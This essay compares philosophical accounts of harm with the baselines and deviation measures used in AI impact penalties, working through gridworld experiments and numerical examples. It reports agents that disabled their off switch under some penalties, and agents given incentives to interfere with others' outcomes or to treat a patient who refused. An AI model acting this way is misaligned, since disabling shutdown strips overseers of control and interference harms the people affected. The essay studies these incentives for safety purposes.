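# Philosophical accounts of harm and the baselines of AI impact measures

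## What do accounts of harm and AI impact measures each compare?

An impact measure is a rule for training an artificial agent that lowers the agent's score the more the agent changes the world around it. Researchers call the point of reference for measuring that change the baseline. Many moral philosophers who try to define harm hold that to harm someone is to leave that person worse off than in a certain comparison case, which they also call a baseline. Some of the candidates look alike in both fields, such as how things stood before or how they would have gone otherwise. Whether a baseline that gives wrong verdicts about harm would also give an agent wrong incentives depends on the exact definitions.

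### The side-effects problem

The usual example of a side effect is a robot that must cross a room with a vase in its direct path. If the designer's instructions cover only reaching the far wall and the time taken, a well-trained robot breaks the vase, because going round it would take a second or two longer. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, defined a side effect on the podcast AXRP as an impact on the environment that is unnecessary for the agent's objective.

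A ban on irreversible acts would save the vase, but it would also prevent some tasks that the designer wants done. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) gave the example of a second agent asked to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. They therefore looked for a penalty on disruption that was large enough to make the robot go around the vase but small enough to let the other agent break the eggs.

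Defining the impact penalty exactly requires a few terms from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect numerical reward. The *state* $s_t$ is the whole situation at time step $t$, including where the robot stands and whether the vase is intact. The *action* $a_t$ is what the agent does in that state, and the *reward* $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the number it receives for doing so. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest total reward, usually counting later rewards slightly less than earlier ones. Designers also assume a *noop*, the action of doing nothing for one time step, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

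Krakovna and colleagues give the agent this total reward at each step:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows the action and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state for the same moment. The *deviation measure* $d$ turns the difference between the two into a number, and $\beta$ is a weight the designer picks. The product $\beta \cdot d$ is the *impact penalty*. With a sensible $\beta$, the penalty outweighs the small gain from walking through the vase but not the large gain from breaking the eggs.

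A penalty on all change, including good change, needs some justification. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the reward that a designer really wants into a part for the task and a part for how the agent should treat everything else. The task part is fairly easy to write down, but the other part is open-ended, and a penalty on large changes serves as a rough substitute for it. This substitution assumes that people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to suit themselves.

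### Where the penalty came from

Lindner and colleagues begin their history with a 2016 survey of AI safety problems by Amodei and colleagues, which discussed penalising impact. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein 2017; title page dated 2015) also subtracts a penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein worried that a very powerful AI with a harmless-sounding goal, such as filtering spam, could achieve it by shutting down the internet. They gave the AI the utility function $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ rewards the goal, $R$ measures impact and $\mu$ is the weight on $R$. They capped $u$ but not $R$, so that no success at the task could outweigh an arbitrarily large disruption.

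For their baseline they took the world in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagined the start signal passing along a wire through a noisy medium, say an unstable gas, with a tiny chance of interruption. The AI then compares how probable various futures are if the signal arrives (call this event $X$) with how probable they are if it does not. At the level of single particles every future would differ, so they described each world $w$ by a very long list $V_w$ of assorted quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One of their several candidates for $R$ is the largest gap that opens for any combination of values:

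$$R = \max_w |P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)|$$

These are ordinary conditional probabilities. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge in a footnote that a counterfactual comparison might be better for someone who cares about what the AI causes rather than what its being on is evidence for, but they leave this aside for simplicity. Philosophers of harm usually use counterfactual comparisons.

On the AXRP podcast, Krakovna credited Armstrong and Levinstein with the first comparison to inaction. The first version of her own group's 2018 paper introduced relative reachability as a deviation measure. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) generalised it to attainable utility and introduced a baseline that updates as the agent acts. Krakovna and colleagues used a variant of that baseline in a later version of their paper. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*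 (2026) extends attainable utility to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the penalty's weight while the system runs to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

### Three baselines

The *starting-state baseline* is the state of the world when the agent began, $s'_t = s_0$. Turner and colleagues point out that each choice of baseline rests on an assumption about how the environment came to suit the designer's real aims. Here the assumption is that the initial state already suited them.

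The *initial inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in at time $t$ if the agent had done nothing since the start, $s'_t = s_t^{(0)}$, where the superscript marks the time step at which the imagined inaction begins. The assumption behind it is that processes already under way at the start, such as people going about their work, will lead to a good state if the agent leaves them alone. This baseline differs a little from Armstrong and Levinstein's world without the AI because, as Lindner and colleagues note, an idle robot can influence what happens merely by being there.

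The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action, $s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)}$. The agent's earlier actions are unchanged. Turner and colleagues assume here that the surrounding processes, including other people, keep readjusting to what the agent does.

Suppose an agent starts at noon in a room with a running clock and takes one action a minute. By 12:03 it has moved a cup from the table to a shelf. At 12:05 it finishes its last action, a step towards the door.

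| Baseline | Clock | Cup | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 12:00 | on the table | where it began |
| Initial inaction | 12:05 | on the table | where it began |
| Stepwise inaction | 12:05 | on the shelf | one pace further from the door |

The stepwise comparison can miss effects that show only later. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase falls off the end two steps later, the vase is still whole in both states when they are compared straight after the action. Krakovna and colleagues therefore also compare *inaction rollouts*, which predict what follows from each state if the agent does nothing from then on. They argue that the other two baselines each create a bad incentive. One encourages interference, in which an agent stops changes it did not cause, and the other encourages offsetting, in which it undoes its own effects to get back to the baseline.

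### Two deviation measures

Reachability is the simpler way to turn a difference between states into a number. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If $\gamma_r$ is 1, then in a world without chance events $R$ is simply 1 when the agent can get to $y$ at all and 0 when it cannot. The obvious measure is then *unreachability*, $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. Its drawback is that it hits its maximum at the first irreversible act, so that a hundred broken vases cost no more than one. *Relative reachability* takes the average loss of reachability over all $n$ possible states $y$, counting a gain as zero:

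$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{y} \max\big(0,\, R(s'_t; y) - R(s_t; y)\big)$$

*Attainable utility* replaces the list of states with $m$ auxiliary reward functions, that is, goals other than the agent's own. For goal number $i$, $V_i(s)$ is the highest total reward that the agent could collect from state $s$ if it pursued that goal alone:

$$d_{AU} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big|V_i(s_t) - V_i(s'_t)\big|$$

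The idea is that an agent that preserves its ability to achieve many goals probably also preserves its ability to achieve the one its designer should have specified, even if nobody knows which one that is. Turner and colleagues chose the auxiliary goals at random, and in their small grid worlds as few as five were enough to prevent side effects.

In a hypothetical room, a robot is on the near or far side and a vase is whole or broken, which gives four states. The robot starts on the near side with the vase whole, and one action takes it across, either through the vase, breaking it, or around it. Since nothing else moves and the robot acts only once, all three baselines are this starting state. From there the robot can reach all four states, but after breaking the vase it can reach only the two in which the vase is broken. The undiscounted relative reachability penalty is therefore $(1 + 1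 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5$ for going through the vase and 0 for going around it.

For attainable utility, this example uses two auxiliary goals and a discount factor of 0.9. One goal gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the vase is whole, and the other gives 1 for every step the robot spends on the near side. At the baseline, each goal has a value of $1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$. After the robot goes through the vase, the first goal has a value of 0, and the second has a value of 9 because the robot needs a step to walk back. The deviation is the average change in value, $(10 + 1)/2 = 5.5$. For the detour, it is $(0 + 1)/2 = 0.5$.

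| Deviation measure | Through the vase | Around it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, undiscounted | 1 | 0 |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted | 0.5 | 0 |
| Relative reachability, discount 0.9 | 0.475 | 0.0475 |
| Attainable utility, discount 0.9 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

If the robot earns 1 for arriving and loses 0.1 for the time taken on the straight path or 0.3 on the detour, its total under the undiscounted relative reachability penalty is $0.9 - 0.5\beta$ for going through and 0.7 for going around. It takes the detour whenever $\beta$ is above 0.4. In a room full of separately breakable vases, the same counting gives a penalty of 0.5 for breaking one, 0.75 for breaking two and 0.875 for breaking three, so the penalty rises with each broken vase, but by less each time.

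The size of an attainable utility number depends on the size of the rewards the auxiliary goals give, so Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the total value of those goals when the agent does nothing. They penalize gains in attainable utility as well as losses because an agent that expects its operators to switch it off can pursue every goal better by hiding from them, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues saw something similar when they used the initial inaction baseline. Agents with loss-only versions of the two measures disabled an off switch, while agents with versions that penalized change in either direction left it alone. They add that penalizing gains can also interfere with changes that people want.

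### Four accounts of harm

Philosophers of harm use a baseline in much the same way, but for a person instead of the environment. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* describes comparing someone's welfare in her actual state with her welfare in some comparison state. Some accounts make no comparison and count certain states, such as pain, as harms in themselves. Unruh's footballer who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal is harmed in one respect, though she may be better off overall. Immerman's *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account* is mainly about overall harm.

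On the *temporal account*, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they were before.

On the *counterfactual comparative account*, which Immerman calls the most popular at present, an act harms someone if they would have been better off had it not occurred. Immerman defends a related view, the *worse-than-nothing account*, on which an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them. The two accounts can compare an act with different alternatives. Suppose you bop me on the shoulder. If you hadn't, you would have pulled my hair, but if you had left me alone, you would have pestered the person next to me. The first account compares the bop with the hair-pulling, and the second compares it with the pestering. Doing nothing *to me* is a weaker condition than a noop, because you could still bother my neighbour.

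On the *normal-course account*, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would be in the normal course of events. "Normal" may mean what usually happens to that person or to people generally.

On the *entitlement account*, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they are entitled to be. Tahzib, in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*, quotes the legal philosopher Joseph Raz for the underlying idea: "One can harm another by denying him what is due to him." Immerman discusses a similar account based on the agent's duties, in which the baseline is the agent doing the moral minimum, meeting every obligation and no more.

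The accounts all agree on easy cases. Immerman's example is a cat that scratches him, but it is hard to say what a cat owes anyone, so suppose instead that a passer-by scratches a stranger's arm for no reason. The stranger's welfare is 10 before the scratch and 8 after it. If the passer-by had not scratched, she would have walked on and the stranger would have stayed at 10. Walks down the street normally end without a scratch, so the normal outcome is also 10. Strangers owe one another at least that much restraint, so the stranger would also be at 10 if the passer-by had done what she owed. Every baseline is 10, and every account finds a harm of 2. The accounts agree here because nothing apart from the act itself was changing or about to change, which is also why the three AI baselines coincided in the room with the vase.

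Accounts of harm and impact measures still compare different things. A judgment about harm concerns one recipient at a time. As Immerman observes, a devastating point in a political debate harms one candidate and helps the other. An impact penalty is a single number for the whole environment, and neither formula above includes anyone's welfare. If the robot cuts someone's hand while crossing the room, relative reachability penalizes the cut only because the robot can no longer reach states in which the hand is unhurt, or takes longer to reach them.

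## When does a wrong verdict about harm become a wrong incentive?

A counterexample to an account of harm is a case where the account is wrong about whether one person harmed another. An agent trained with a similar baseline may make the same mistake, depending on how closely the two baselines match and what other actions the agent could take.

### Which baseline resembles which account

The comparison includes two more AI baselines. A *default-policy baseline* is the result of a chosen standard way of acting, which need not be doing nothing. A *permission baseline* is a rule that counts only the changes an agent had no authority to make. No published work appears to compare all the baselines with all the accounts, so the pairings below are inferences from the definitions. The pairings get looser towards the bottom.

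| AI baseline | Nearest account of harm | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Temporal | The account looks back to just before the act, the baseline to the start of the run |
| Initial inaction | Counterfactual comparative | The account removes one act, the baseline everything the agent has done |
| Stepwise inaction | Counterfactual comparative | The account substitutes whatever the agent would have done instead, the baseline always a noop |
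| Default policy | Normal-course | The designer picks the standard, which may not be what normally happens |
| Permission | Entitlement | Permission concerns what the agent may do, entitlement what the other person is owed |

The stepwise inaction baseline is even closer to the worse-than-nothing account, which also compares an act with doing nothing. Immerman specifies that this means doing nothing only for the duration of the act. If his son knocks over his daughter's Lego tower, the comparison is with the boy doing nothing for just those few seconds.

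The nearest earlier work comes from Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*. They turned the counterfactual comparative account into a penalty for decision-making algorithms. Suppose an agent takes action $a$, with outcome $y$, and $U$ is the utility of the person affected. Let $\bar{a}$ be a default action and $y^*$ the outcome it would have had in the same circumstances. The harm is then

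$$h = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; U(\bar{a}, y^*) - U(a, y))\big]$$

and the agent maximizes $U - \lambda h$, where the weight $\lambda$ expresses how averse it is to causing harm. The shape is that of an impact penalty, though their related-work section does not discuss impact measures. Their default need not be inaction either. For a medicine it might be a placebo, and for a negligent doctor it might be standard clinical practice, so their definition has a foot in both the counterfactual and the default-policy rows.

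Later definitions also start by comparing two decisions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) cites the counterfactual comparative account and measures an AI's harm against a baseline decision. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts someone as harmed if the action that is better on average turns out worse for that individual. In work on side effects, *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which presents a set of test environments, adopts the split between baseline and deviation measure. It says a full account of an agent's effects would need theories of causality and moral responsibility, which it leaves aside.

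### Where the pairs come apart

The two fields also use baselines for different purposes. Philosophers use them to judge acts, while the side-effects literature, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, uses them to measure impact and constrain behaviour, not to evaluate performance.

That judgment concerns one act, whereas the penalty from the starting-state or initial inaction baseline applies to the state at every time step. In the four-state room with the vase, a broken vase gives an undiscounted relative reachability penalty of 0.5. If the robot breaks the vase on its third step out of twenty, it receives a starting-state penalty of 0.5 on that step and on each of the seventeen that follow. The total is 9 (before the weight $\beta$), although one broken vase would not count as eighteen harms on any account of harm. With a stepwise penalty, the robot receives the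 0.5 only once. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) gives this repeated penalty as one reason for choosing the stepwise inaction baseline.

The deviation measures also leave out welfare. The essay *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* argues that people care about how well they can achieve their goals, and that a physical difference is necessary but not sufficient for an event to matter to them. A crude measure of changed objects would miss events such as losing one's keys, failing a critical test or having one's heart broken. Attainable utility fits this idea better, but its formula measures the agent's ability to achieve goals as a proxy for that of the people around it.

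Harm also includes only changes for the worse, while some penalties count every change. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases relative to an idle plant. The system would choose a reaction that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a larger amount of harmless waste. Adjusting the penalty's weight doesn't help, because a high weight keeps the plant shut and a lower one still allows the toxic reaction. If the system found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage that too. An idle plant seems a sensible baseline here. The problem comes from treating all waste alike, which counterexamples about baselines could not have revealed.

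A penalty that counts only decreases is closer to harm in this respect. The 2025 altruism paper uses such a penalty with its stepwise baseline, averaging only the negative changes in the estimated value of several imagined goals.

### From verdict to incentive

Suppose an agent must choose between actions $a$ and $b$, with task rewards $r_a$ and $r_b$ and deviations $d_a$ and $d_b$. It chooses $a$ if $r_a - \beta d_a > r_b - \beta d_b$, which rearranges to

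$$r_a - r_b > \beta\,(d_a - d_b)$$

Adding the same amount to both deviations does not change the choice between $a$ and $b$. But a verdict of harm depends on whether $a$ leaves someone below the baseline, whatever $b$ would do. So a wrong verdict alters behaviour only if the penalty differs between the available actions, and the difference favours the wrong action and is large enough to outweigh the task rewards.

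Immerman argues against the temporal account with a case he calls Slow Decline. A patient has a disease that makes him feel worse and worse. His doctor treats him, and he keeps declining, but more slowly than he would have without the treatment. He is worse off after the treatment than before, so on the temporal account the doctor harmed him, which is plainly wrong. Immerman gives no numbers, so suppose that the patient's health starts at 10 and ends at 7 with treatment or 4 without, and that the deviation is the difference in health.

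| | Treat | Do not treat |
|---|---|---|
| Final health | 7 | 4 |
| Change since the start (temporal account) | −3 | −6 |
| Starting-state penalty | $3\beta$ | $6\beta$ |
| Inaction penalty on all changes | $3\beta$ | 0 |
| Inaction penalty on decreases only | 0 | 0 |

With the starting-state baseline, the agent receives a penalty for treating the patient, but the penalty for leaving him alone is twice as large. The agent therefore does better by treating him at any positive $\beta$, even with no task reward for healing. The temporal account gives the wrong verdict in this case, but the agent still has an incentive to do the right thing.

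The inaction baseline can instead combine a right verdict with a wrong incentive. (Its initial and stepwise versions are the same when there is only one decision.) The counterfactual comparative account correctly implies that the doctor benefits the patient by 3. But an agent that is penalized for every change from the baseline receives a penalty of $3\beta$ for treating the patient and none for standing by, so it withholds treatment unless the task reward for giving it is more than $3\beta$. Penalizing only decreases fixes this, because neither option is then penalized and the task reward alone decides.

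The starting-state agent had a reason to resist a change that everybody happened to want it to resist. Suppose instead that the patient has refused the treatment and wants to spend his remaining time at home. No number in the table changes, so the penalties are still $3\beta$ and $6\beta$, but they now give the agent a reason to treat him against his will. On the temporal account, an agent that respects the refusal leaves him 6 worse off and so harms him, if withholding treatment counts as an act. In this case the wrong verdict does come with a wrong incentive.

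In an example from Richens and colleagues, two drugs have the same survival rate, but only one does harm. Half the patients with a disease die if nobody treats them. A mild drug cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% live. A risky drug cures 80% and kills 20%, so again 80% live. But half of those killed by the risky drug, 10% of all patients, would have survived untreated. With no treatment as the default, survival worth 1 and harm weighted by $\lambda$, the expected score is 0.8 for the mild drug and $0.8 - 0.1\lambda$ for the risky one, so any positive $\lambda$ favors the mild drug. A starting-state penalty that depends only on whether the patient lives would be the same on average for both drugs and would give the agent no reason to prefer either.

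They also prove a theorem about *factual* objectives, which depend only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome that actually occurred. An action is *strictly harmful* if some other action would have served the person at least as well, on average, with less expected harm relative to the default. If people's preferences depend at least partly on outcomes, then for every factual objective there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which maximizing that objective can mean choosing a strictly harmful action. A starting-state penalty is factual because the starting state is part of the circumstances, so the theorem seems to cover it, at least for single decisions, which is the setting of the proof. The theorem establishes that such cases exist, but not how often an agent would meet one.

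### Testing penalties in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested different penalties in *gridworlds*, tiny simulated worlds in which an agent moves from square to square. Their agents learned by *tabular Q-learning*, in which the agent keeps a table estimating the long-run reward for each action in each state and corrects the estimates with experience. Training lasted 10,000 episodes, each a fresh run from the start. The agent acted at random at first, did so less and less over the first 9,000 episodes, and in the last 1,000 always took the action with the highest estimate. It also had a perfect model of what a noop would lead to, which a real agent would have to learn.

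They combined the three baselines with three deviation measures: unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. For the last two, they tried versions that count only decreases and versions that count all changes. They ran unreachability and relative reachability with and without discounting, but ran attainable utility only with discounting because it had convergence problems without it.

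Each world had a performance score, hidden from the agent, that measured what the designer wanted on both the task and safety. Krakovna and colleagues scaled it so that 1 stands for the desired behaviour and 0 for the unsafe behaviour, and averaged the results over 20 runs with different random seeds. For each penalty in each world, they tried eight values of the penalty weight $\beta$ from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the highest average performance over the last 100 episodes. The failures are therefore more informative than the successes. A score of 0 means that none of the eight weights did better than the unsafe behaviour, while a high score shows only that at least one weight worked. Outside a gridworld, a designer has no hidden score to use in choosing that weight.

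A penalty cannot change an agent's choice between two routes if it is the same for both, as one of the worlds shows. A box stands between the agent and a goal worth 50 points, and each move loses 1 point. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, and the agent can push it back later but then ends up on the other side of it. The agent cannot restore the exact original arrangement after either route, so the unreachability penalty is at its maximum of 1 for both. Agents with that penalty scored 0 under all three baselines, the same as agents with no penalty. Relative reachability and attainable utility penalize the corner route more because it closes off more possibilities, and agents with either measure scored close to 1 under every baseline.

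A constant penalty cancels out between two routes of equal length, but the agent incurs it more often on a longer route, so it still has a reason to finish sooner. In a second gridworld, where an agent could interfere with a dish of sushi on its way to a customer, the unreachability penalty from the starting state was also permanently at its maximum. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of the work, likens this to a penalty for moving, which gave the agent no reason to interfere.

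### The off switch

Krakovna and colleagues used a gridworld from Turner and colleagues to test whether agents let people shut them down. In it, an off switch ends the episode before the agent can reach its goal, unless the agent disables the switch first.

| Deviation measure | Starting-state baseline | Initial inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | left the switch alone | left the switch alone |
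| Relative reachability or attainable utility, decreases only | left the switch alone | disabled it |
| Relative reachability or attainable utility, all changes | left the switch alone | left the switch alone |

Krakovna and colleagues suggest that the starting-state agents left the switch alone because disabling it is irreversible. The split under the initial inaction baseline follows from the definitions. An agent that does nothing is switched off and can then achieve nothing. Suppose its attainable utility is 0 in that baseline and 10 once it has disabled the switch, and that reaching the goal is worth 1. If the penalty covers only decreases, the gain of 10 is not penalized, so the agent disables the switch and collects its reward. If the penalty covers all changes, the penalty for disabling the switch is $10\beta$, which is more than the reward whenever $\beta$ is above 0.1.

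The decreases-only versions did worse here because the gain they ignore is the agent's own. One might expect them to imitate an account of harm better, since making someone better off is not harming them, but an account of harm would apply to the operators, who have lost the ability to stop the agent. The agents that disabled the switch had the same baseline as those that did not, so nobody could have predicted from a counterexample about baselines which agents would disable it.

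The result also depends on how the designer models a shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues note that the pattern did not hold in another gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck while the episode continues. They have no off-switch results of their own for the stepwise inaction baseline, because their method of calculating inaction rollouts assumes an environment without chance events, and the off-switch environment has them.

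## Does a starting-state baseline share the faults of the temporal account?

On the temporal account, as Unruh (2024) states it in *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm*, someone suffers a harm if she is worse off at a time $t_1$ than she was at an earlier time $t_0$. This becomes the starting-state baseline if $t_0$ is the moment an agent begins its run and we compare states of the whole environment instead of one person's welfare.

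The main attraction of both the starting-state baseline and the temporal account is that nobody has to work out what would have happened otherwise. Immerman notes that counterfactual accounts in other areas of philosophy are full of problems, and that a before-and-after comparison avoids them. For a designer the benefit is practical, because the agent needs only a record of the starting state, whereas the inaction baselines need a prediction of what a noop would lead to. In *Harm*, Rabenberg (2015) calls the temporal account the historical view. He found that it matched his intuitions in a long series of cases before he reached one that made him give it up.

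### Outside causes

Immerman objects that the temporal account does not hold outside causes constant. In his case Slow Decline, a doctor slows a patient's worsening disease, so comparing the patient's health before and after treatment measures the combined effect of the disease and the treatment. Medical researchers avoid this by comparing patients who got a treatment with patients who didn't. Immerman counts the disease as external because the treatment did not cause it and it would have persisted anyway. If the treatment had given the patient a second illness, that illness would not be external, and the right comparison would be with a patient who had neither the treatment nor the second illness.

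Let $W_0$ be the patient's welfare before the act, $W_1$ his welfare afterwards, and $W_1^*$ what his welfare would have been if only the outside causes had been at work. Then

$$W_1 - W_0 = (W_1 - W_1^*) + (W_1^* - W_0)$$

With the earlier numbers for Slow Decline, this is $-3 = 3 - 6$. The doctor contributed a gain of 3 and the disease a loss of 6, but only the total counts on the temporal account.

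A starting-state penalty also includes whatever outside causes do to the environment. If the agent cannot affect them, that part of the penalty cancels out. If it can stop them, it can lower its penalty by doing so. Suppose that an outside event would raise the deviation from the starting state to $D$, that stopping it would keep the deviation at a smaller value $d$, that $n$ steps remain, and that stopping it costs $c$ in task reward. Ignoring discounting, the agent gains by stopping the event whenever

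$$\beta n (D - d) > c$$

The left side grows with the number of steps, so an agent with a longer run ahead gains more by preventing changes to its surroundings, even changes people want. The temporal account wrongly blames the doctor for the patient's disease. A starting-state baseline similarly penalizes an agent for changes it didn't cause, which gives it a reason to prevent them, whether the change is someone falling ill or someone eating lunch.

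### The sushi restaurant

Krakovna and colleagues tested for this behavior in a gridworld modeled on a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish of sushi sits on a belt that moves one square to the right after each of the agent's actions. If the dish reaches the end, a hungry person eats it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode, and there is no penalty for moving. It can reach the goal without touching the sushi by going left and then down. It interferes if it instead takes an equally short route through the dish's square, because entering that square takes the sushi off the belt.

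An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on the hidden performance measure, because it left the dish alone most of the time. The penalties gave these results, where 1 is the desired behavior and 0 is interference:

| Deviation measure | Starting-state baseline | Initial inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | no interference, similar to no penalty | close to 1 | close to 1 |
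| Relative reachability | 0 | close to 1 | close to 1 |
| Attainable utility | 0 | close to 1 | close to 1 |

Discounting made little difference, and neither did the choice between penalizing all changes and penalizing only decreases.

The zeros are striking because each score comes from the best of eight penalty weights. Even a weight of 0.1 made an agent that usually left the dish alone take it. But the two routes are equally long, so $c$ in the inequality above is 0, and any positive weight can determine the choice. The experiment therefore shows the direction of the incentive but not its strength. It also doesn't show how often an agent would face such a situation elsewhere, because Krakovna and colleagues designed this world to bring out interference.

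The arithmetic is easier to follow in a smaller version with made-up rules, which leaves out the agent's position. The dish can be on the first square of the belt, on the second square, off the belt, or eaten. It starts on the first square, and the belt carries it to the second and then to the diner. The agent can take the dish off the belt from either square but can put it back only on the second.

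All four states are reachable from the start. Once the diner has eaten the sushi, only one is, so the undiscounted relative reachability penalty is $3/4$. When the dish is off the belt, three states are still reachable and the penalty is $1/4$, the same as when the dish is on the second square. Over five steps, an agent that does nothing receives a penalty of $1/4$ once and $3/4$ four times, while an agent that takes the dish immediately receives a penalty of $1/4$ five times.

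| Starting-state penalty over five steps | Do nothing | Take the dish |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | $3.25\beta$ | $1.25\beta$ |
| Unreachability | $5\beta$ | $5\beta$ |

Under the initial inaction baseline, doing nothing matches the baseline exactly and costs 0.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) turns this comparison into a formal definition. Take away the task reward, so that the agent receives only the auxiliary reward (here, the impact penalty with a minus sign). Let $\pi'$ be a baseline policy such as doing nothing, and let $W_\pi(s_0)$ be the total auxiliary reward for following policy $\pi$ from the initial state. There is an interference incentive if some policy $\pi_{\text{int}}$ satisfies

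$$W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

In the small sushi world, $-1.25\beta$ is greater than $-3.25\beta$ for any positive $\beta$, so the incentive exists.

The paper applies the definition to a different remedy for side effects, an extra reward for being able to carry out possible future tasks. In a two-state example, staying in the initial state earns more of this reward than following the baseline policy does, for most distributions of future tasks. An agent rewarded for keeping its options open can thus have a reason to freeze the world, even if its designer never specified the starting state as a baseline.

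### Why unreachability did not interfere

In their introduction, Krakovna and colleagues give a general argument that also covers unreachability. If an irreversible event would put the starting state out of reach, an agent that has to keep that state reachable has a reason to prevent the event. The argument assumes that the agent can keep the starting state reachable by intervening. In the sushi restaurant it could not, so the penalty was at its maximum on both routes.

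The interference returns if we change the made-up rules slightly so that the agent can also put the dish back on the first square. The starting state then stays reachable for as long as the dish is uneaten, so an agent that takes the dish incurs no penalty, while an agent that does nothing incurs a penalty of $\beta$ on each of the four steps after the meal. This gives the unreachability agent the incentive that Krakovna and colleagues predicted.

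The objection to the temporal account predicts that the penalty will include changes the agent did not cause. It does not predict whether the agent will then interfere, which depends on the deviation measure and on what the agent can physically undo. Two of the three measures behaved as the analogy with the temporal account suggests. The third did not, because it failed to distinguish the two outcomes, the same flaw that made it useless in the world with the box.

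### Improvements that never arrive

The diner in the sushi restaurant shows another weakness of the temporal account. He is hungry both before and after the agent takes the dish. He is no worse off than before, so on the temporal account the agent has not harmed him.

Rabenberg gave up the historical view because of a similar case, which he calls Sniffles. Bob has a cold and will recover today unless someone warms the room by a few degrees, which would keep the germs alive for another day without making the cold worse. Warming the room seems to harm Bob, yet it never leaves him worse off than he was before. Suppose his health is 6 with the cold and 10 without it, and an agent begins its run while he is ill.

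| | Warm the room | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's health at the end of the day | 6 | 10 |
| Starting-state penalty on all changes | 0 | $4\beta$ |
| Starting-state penalty on decreases only | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty on decreases from his health before the cold | $4\beta$ | 0 |

An agent penalized for every change has a reason to keep Bob ill. If the penalty applies only to decreases, the agent no longer has that reason, but nothing discourages it from warming the room if doing so helps with its task.

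The last row follows Unruh's reply to a similar case, in which a doctor gives a drug that delays a patient's recovery. She compares the patient with how he was before he fell ill, and holds that the doctor makes his harm more severe by prolonging it. This works well for a patient with a medical history, but a starting-state agent has no history from before its run, so its designer would have to supply one and decide how far back to go.

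Judith Thomson tried to save the historical view by counting a reduced chance of becoming better off as a way of becoming worse off. Rabenberg rejects this for three reasons. Her move would turn every prevented benefit into a harm. A person who is as well off as possible has no chance of becoming better off, so such chances cannot be part of well-being. And people want good chances for the sake of the benefits, whereas they want the parts of well-being for their own sake. These are objections to a theory of welfare, and a designer can accept all three and still penalize lost chances as a useful warning sign. Relative reachability comes close to doing so, since the penalty rises when a state the agent could once have brought about becomes unreachable. In the real sushi experiment, this did not protect the diner, because the meal itself also made states unreachable and the penalty has no way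 to rank one loss as worse than the other.

### Suffering harm and doing harm

Unruh defends the temporal account mainly by arguing that its critics confuse whether someone is in a harmed state with whether somebody harmed them. In her version of the doctor case, a drug slightly slows a terminally ill patient's decline. The patient is still worse off than before, so on the temporal account she suffers harm, which seems right. It would be wrong to conclude that the doctor harmed the patient, but the temporal account, as Unruh uses it, leaves that question to a separate account of harming.

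She pairs it with a threshold for being badly off to handle cases such as a patient born with a painful condition. He has never been better off, so he doesn't count as harmed when compared with his past. Similarly, if an agent starts its run in a burning building, the fire is part of its baseline, and a penalty on all changes discourages the agent from putting it out. A threshold would help in both cases, but it requires specifying what counts as a bad state.

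A penalty based on Unruh's comparison would measure how far people's well-being has fallen and for how long. In a deliberately simple illustration, she multiplies the loss by its duration, so a fall from 100 to 50 that lasts ten years has a severity of 500. A starting-state penalty accumulates in much the same way. Repeated penalties for one broken vase look odd if each represents a new harm, but less odd if their total represents the severity of one lasting harm.

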